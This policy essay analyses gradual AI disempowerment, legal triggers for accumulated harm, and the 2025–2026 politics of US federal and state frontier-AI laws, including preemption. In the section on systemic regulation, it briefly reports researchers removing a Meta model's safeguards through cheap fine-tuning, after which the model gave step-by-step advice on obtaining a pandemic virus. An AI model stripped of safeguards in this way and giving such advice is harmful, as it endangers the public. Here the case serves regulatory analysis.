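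Unlike in Kasirzadeh's theory, most of the steps here do not harm the people who take them, so a regulator who added up injuries might find none until very late. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that this risk is hard to manage at its source because people want capable AI, so most of the work would have to come later, in deciding how society uses AI and how people make a living.

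Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who lost their wages would not lose all their income. They would still own companies and machines, AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Since only a few people own much capital, Davidson expects power to become concentrated among them rather than humans losing it altogether. He also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let competition ruin them if honest AI advisers warned them about it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems are faithful to people is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by unfaithful AI.

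Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state that continues to enforce property rights. And people can keep formal power after they lose real power. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates. That comparison is imperfect, though, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

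Rentier states also provide only suggestive evidence. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Established democracies might therefore remain democratic long after they stopped needing their citizens' work. But Norway still needs its workers, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost none.

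Even if Davidson is right about who ends up with power, most people would lose theirs. It may matter little to an ordinary citizen whether a machine makes the decisions or a few hundred people who own machines do.

### Whether societies would respond in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both theories treat society as passive because they include feedback that makes harm worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or freedoms organise, strike and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Countries also differ, so the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may not follow the same path as the United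 States.

The criticism is fair for most of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which very little goes right, but Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop working. In the model above, Jedlička's argument means that *r* rises as the damage grows, because people fight back harder. If it rises fast enough, there is no collapse.

But resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and textile factories spread anyway. Strikes also depend on employers needing workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Resistance can also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks that conflict over AI could turn violent. Jedlička also concedes that societies' past escapes from technological dangers may be a poor guide, since people tend to study the societies that survived.

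Davidson gives another reason to expect a response in time. A slow loss of influence would let people study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden takeover would leave no time. It may therefore make sense to work on sudden risks now and leave gradual ones for later. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because the companies that gain from replacing people can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Early signs could also be misleading. In their simplified model, wages rise at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete, so voters who judged by their pay would think things were going well until shortly before the collapse.

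### Why markets and laws overlook these risks

If these dangers are real, someone needs a reason to prevent them. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) argues that neither AI companies nor most lawmakers do enough to prevent them. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for an event that is hard to predict, has extreme effects and seems obvious afterwards.

Kolt, a legal scholar, compares the harm from careless AI to carbon emissions. If an AI tool writes software with security flaws, much of the damage falls on people who use that software and have never heard of the tool. Lawsuits would do little for them, for much the same reasons Shavell gave. Kolt adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

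Laws often fail to cover diffuse harms because they define harm as something that happens to individuals. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed its five principles to "you". Canada's draft AI law counted only harm to an individual's body, mind, property or finances. An advertising system that made each voter slightly less likely to vote might change the result of an election without violating anyone's rights.

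Kolt criticized drafts from 2023 and earlier, and the EU's final AI Act and the American frontier laws have since narrowed some of the gaps. The American laws still don't cover slow damage to institutions, so Kolt's criticism holds up best on that point.

Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied methods that won't all fail together, choose rules they can expand quickly, keep testing new approaches, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. This is sensible advice for both sudden attacks and slow decline, but calling both black swans hides a difference in how much warning there is. An attack may come with none, while slow decline should leave traces for years, so a law against it could respond to measurements.

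### A trigger based on totals

The American frontier AI laws cover harm from a single incident. A law against accumulated harm would need an indicator to track over time, a limit on the total, and a way to assign duties when no single company caused the result. Pollution and banking rules already have all three, so lawmakers would not have to invent the idea.

Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a river or lake can receive each day and still meet its quality standard. They divide that amount among the sources:

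total limit = permitted discharges + runoff and natural sources + safety margin

A factory can break the law by exceeding its share of the allowed pollution, even if its waste alone would have done no noticeable harm. The law is weaker on farm runoff, which doesn't come from any particular pipe and mostly needs no federal permit.

Banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis work in a similar way. Regulators compare a country's total private borrowing, as a percentage of national income, with its long-run trend. The international guideline suggests that banks start holding extra capital once borrowing is 2 percentage points above the trend. The extra amount rises to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. Regulators can depart from the guideline, and they can require the extra capital without proving that any bank did something wrong.

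Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for AI, with separate bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their data, as financial regulators do. Central control over the most advanced systems would deal with decisive risk. Such a scheme would still lack much of what already exists for water and banking.

| | Water pollution | Bank lending | Trust in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Pollutant in the water | Borrowing compared with income | How well voters tell real recordings from fakes |
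| Threshold | Amount that still meets the standard | Gap above the long-run trend | Unknown |
| Who must act | Holders of discharge permits | All banks the rule covers | Undecided |
| Past cases to learn from | Many polluted rivers | Many banking crises | No known collapse |

**Choosing an indicator** is difficult because AI harms can't all be measured in one unit, the way nitrogen pollution can be measured in tonnes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture it produces. Companies could manipulate some of these figures, for example by having a person sign off on decisions AI had made. Wages would be a particularly bad trigger if they rose before they collapsed.

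A total can also hide serious harm. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million American users who were typical of the population, about 14,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. That number would commonly vary by more than 100 by chance, so nobody could detect 60 additional deaths caused by the chatbot from the total alone. Investigators would have a better chance of finding them by reading the conversations. A law would therefore need reports of individual cases as well as totals. But case reports have limits too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that harm can build up over repeated use of AI without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

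Nobody knows where to set the threshold. Biologists can study what nitrogen does to a lake, and bank regulators can study many past crises, but Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence as an open research question. Legislators could limit the harm from a wrong guess by setting several thresholds. A modest fall in an indicator might require only an investigation, while a larger fall that lasted several years would bring new duties for companies. This wouldn't help if a society collapsed suddenly after a long calm, but it would prevent one bad survey from triggering expensive rules.

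The hardest problem is deciding who should be responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women said a drug their mothers took during pregnancy had injured them. They could no longer identify the manufacturer, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from drug companies according to each company's share of the market. A court could similarly divide liability among AI companies by their number of users. But the drug companies had sold essentially the same product, whereas AI systems differ, so a careful developer would pay for harm caused by a careless one.

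Duties like those in banking would be easier to justify than damages. If an indicator passed its threshold, every large AI company might have to strengthen its safeguards unless it could show that its products weren't contributing. Nobody would have to prove who caused the decline. Regulators would still need good evidence that AI was a major cause, because stricter rules for chatbots won't repair trust that politicians or social media destroyed. In the United States, any duty that restricted political speech would also face strict scrutiny, however bad the total harm became.

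The comparison with pollution fails most clearly for gradual disempowerment. Pollution is an unwanted byproduct of manufacturing, but AI companies and their customers want AI to replace human work. A cap on automation would prohibit something valuable and give countries without a cap an advantage. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Among other measures, they suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue, which would grow with AI's role in the economy and wouldn't require proof of harm. The tax would give people money to replace their wages but make them more dependent on the government that collected it.

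## How the choice of target affects support for catastrophic-risk rules

A tax on AI revenue, a licensing agency for frontier models and a better deepfake law all need legislators' votes. People who care most about one kind of AI harm often suspect that the other kind is taking attention away from theirs.

Critics of talk about human extinction made this complaint first. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter distracted people from harm already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. An editorial in *Nature* that June added that talk of doomsday lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. A company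 can endorse rules against a distant danger without giving up much, while fighting rules that would affect this year's products.

Supporters of narrow safety rules have the opposite fear, that a bill covering every AI harm will attract opponents of each of its parts. If a bill has five parts, and a different 10% of legislators can't accept each part, half the chamber will oppose it. Extra parts can also win votes, which is why legislators write large bills. Some broad state measures have done badly. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on discrimination by AI systems in March 2025, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of why Congress should override state AI laws. Such an override could remove frontier model laws along with the bias laws that helped provoke it. But the administration also opposed Illinois's frontier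 law directly, so bias laws are not the only reason it objects to state AI laws.

### What the survey experiments can show

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

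Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Their self-reports therefore don't show talk of extinction crowding out other worries.

These experiments are good evidence about opinion but weak evidence about lawmaking. Survey respondents can call both risks very serious without giving anything up, while a committee chair with time for only one bill has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists, donors and constituents for years. A test closer to lawmaking would have legislative staff assign a fixed number of hearings and measure whether reading about one harm changed how many they gave to the other.

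Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a 2026 session for amending and voting on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. By September, Cruz was working on catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. So a present harm did displace other AI work, but perhaps only for some weeks.

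### The argument that the choice is false

Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), reject the dispute in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that both present and future harms call for oversight at every stage of an AI system's life, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning. Regulators need to examine a model before release whether they are looking for discrimination or for assistance with weapons.

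Some people argue that addressing present AI harms also helps prevent catastrophes. Their best example is *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic output, dangerous information and how easily users can manipulate the model. Liability for present accidents would also teach companies to test more carefully, and legislators who already had an AI statute could amend it when a new danger appeared instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe could in turn bring money and votes to AI regulation from people who don't normally care about bias or privacy.

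Arbel, Tokson and Lin want oversight to continue after a model's release, and their longer article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, shows why. It describes an experiment with a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but after researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards against abusive or fraudulent requests, so a regulator concerned with either diffuse harms or rare attacks has reason to care about what happens after release.

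The strongest reply is that two harms can require oversight at the same stage but still need different work. A virologist who can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen usually can't tell whether the model treats job applicants fairly. Suppose each kind of test takes 10 staff-months per model, and doing both together saves 3 because the testers share access and equipment (all figures are invented). An agency with 60 staff-months can test six models for one kind of harm, but only three for both. Sharing reduces the trade-off, but the agency would still need a larger budget to test all six models for both harms.

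Staff may be even scarcer than money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal proposal from June 2026 relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Experts who spent several years developing these would have less time for other work.

Tokson and colleagues could answer that budgets aren't fixed, because a stronger case for regulation may persuade legislators to fund a larger agency. That is probably true early on, when advocates are trying to pass any AI law at all, and Tokson and colleagues warn that infighting makes this harder. But once an agency's budget is set, its director still has to decide what to test first.

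### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation for why some bills pass easily and others fail, based on whether a law's costs and benefits fall on a small group or on nearly everyone. A small group with a lot at stake has a reason to organise, while people who each gain or lose a little usually don't bother.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to nearly everyone |
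|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Organised groups fight each other | The payers resist, and the law needs a determined champion |
| **Nearly everyone pays** | The few lobby and meet little resistance | The law passes if it is popular and seems worthwhile |

Frontier model laws seem to belong in the top right, because a handful of companies pay for them and everyone else gets a slightly lower chance of dying in a disaster. Wilson thought laws of this kind passed when a skilled advocate could use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

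Laws on sexual deepfakes meet less resistance because they mainly burden the people who make and share the images, who can't openly lobby against them. Platforms bear some cost, but removing reported images is cheap for a large company, and Meta and Snap were among those that supported the Take It Down Act. The act also had a recognisable victim campaigning for it, Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had circulated fake nudes of her. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote.

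A visible victim helps most at this stage, because legislators can picture the harm and would have to explain voting against her. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows a similar contrast between two other federal bills. By August 2026, the Senate had passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a ban on deceptive AI media about federal candidates had only been introduced. Free-speech objections probably explain some of the difference.

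Identifiable victims don't guarantee that a bill will pass or that a law will go unchallenged, though. The bill on lawsuits has stalled in the House, and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools passed almost unopposed but was soon challenged in court. In Wilson's terms, that ban moved the burden from scattered offenders to companies with lawyers. A law can also pass without identifiable victims. California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, passed by large margins although the harm it addressed was mostly diffuse.

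### The Illinois exception

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois legislators overwhelmingly passed the state's frontier law. That vote is harder to explain on Wilson's account, which predicts fierce resistance to such a law. Its costs fall on a few very rich companies, nobody could point to a person whom a frontier model had killed in a catastrophe, and it requires outside audits, which California and New York don't.

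The most likely explanation is that the companies expected to lose little and perhaps to gain. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by the three states as the basis of a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". A developer that already follows California's law has few new duties in Illinois apart from the audit. In return, other states become more likely to copy rules it knows how to follow.

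OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, California's much stricter bill of 2024. Comparing the two bills suggests that a catastrophic-risk law can pass before anyone has been harmed if the companies accept its requirements, but that such a law will be modest. A rule strong enough to make a developer delay a profitable model would impose the kind of concentrated cost Wilson described, and its supporters might need a disaster, or at least a frightening near miss, to pass it.

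Wilson's account passes this test, but only because it depends on the costs and benefits people expect. An analyst can always reconcile the account with a vote afterward by concluding that the companies must have expected to gain. A fairer test would record what companies say a bill will cost them before they take a position. The Illinois case does count against the simpler idea that legislators ignore any harm without identifiable victims.

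### What the White House wanted to leave to states

Several federal proposals would divide the regulation of AI by type of harm, leaving some to the states and moving others to Washington.

Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The listed exemptions did not include election deepfakes, discrimination or catastrophic risk.

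An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump's order left all of these laws in place. Its child-safety exception applied only to the proposed legislation, and the order set no similar limit on the task force.

The White House set out its position in more detail in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it wanted states to keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but not to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still address harms with identifiable victims, but they would lose their main way of preventing catastrophes.

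### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Trahan's office, includes measures on frontier models, layoffs, forecasts of job losses and cybersecurity.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Federal rules would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce them. The draft would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their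 training data, and part of the state's law on labelling AI content. A bill focused on catastrophes would have weakened a measure against ordinary fakes, because labels have to be added when a tool makes an image.

The draft divided even supporters of federal safety rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called overriding the states a "generational mistake". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It described a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers as one that would be an excellent first step.

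In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It kept the frontier rules but left out the measures on jobs. In a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that "can actually pass". This is the clearest recent case of sponsors dropping measures on diffuse harms to help a catastrophic-risk bill pass.

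The sponsors revised the bill again in November 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers assess and manage catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification related to that risk;
- reports to governments about safety or security incidents.

States could still protect children from AI, enforce consumer, privacy, civil rights and criminal law against people and companies that use AI, and set rules for their own AI systems. The three areas don't cover election deepfakes or nudify tools, so state laws on those would stand. States could also require developers to test for discrimination, because the ban on state audits applies only to catastrophic risk.

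In exchange, the federal government would get stronger powers than the states have now. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. But the federal definition of catastrophic risk has the same main limits as the states' definitions, including the single-incident requirement.

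The word "new" is one of two parts of the July text likely to cause disputes. California could argue that its law imposes no new duties because it is already in force, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A judge would have to decide how much weight to give the summary.

The other is incident reporting, which covers more than catastrophes, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required developers to report clusters of suicides among chatbot users, the bill would clearly allow the rule for users under 18, because it protects state laws on harm to minors. For adults, the developer could argue that only the federal government may require such reports, so the state might never learn of those deaths.

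### Who supports a narrower bill

Narrowing the bill changed who supported it. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it overrode too many state laws. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from Trahan's office, the group now backs the bill because it leaves privacy, consumer protection and child safety to the states. Trahan has an obvious interest in publicizing this support, but the explanation is plausible, since a group that works mainly on consumer harms gives up little if the federal government takes over only catastrophic-risk rules.

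Groups that work on catastrophic risk have more to lose. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill only qualified approval. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which would have covered the whole industry. Employees could still report dangers to the new federal office, but federal law wouldn't stop a company from firing them for it. California's and Illinois's protections might survive, because they concern employees rather than the disclosures, audits and reports that the bill reserves for the federal government.

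The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the June draft could remove working state laws before federal testing was ready to replace them. The July bill gives officials 180 days to write the first rules, but its section on state laws contains no matching delay.

Some legislators would let federal and state governments regulate the same harms. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could keep and strengthen their own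 rules, including those on catastrophic risk. That would please the safety groups but give developers less of the uniformity that seems to have won OpenAI's support in Illinois.

| Proposal | What states could still regulate | What would pass to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Child safety, most data-centre rules and state use of AI, under the law it asks for | Other AI rules that conflict with the national policy, if Congress agrees |
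| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Use and deployment of AI | Model development, including catastrophic risk, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Child safety, consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, crime, state use of AI | Disclosure and audits on catastrophic risk; incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | All harms, with stricter rules if they wish | No area exclusively; a federal minimum for frontier models |

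Many advocates on both sides of the older dispute now want binding federal safety standards that leave states free to go further. In September 2026, 20 organisations asked the Senate for such standards in a letter published by ARI (2026). Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge also signed, so its support for the FRONTIER Act doesn't mean it likes giving up state laws.

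The letter is evidence that the two groups of advocates need not take support from each other. But the coalition still had to set priorities. It treated standards and independent testing for the most advanced models as the minimum, and mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention.

None of the federal bills was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in a House committee in September, and in November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on an unpublished text. Bills that haven't passed will lapse on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect, so a new Congress would be deciding whether to override state laws that companies had begun to follow.
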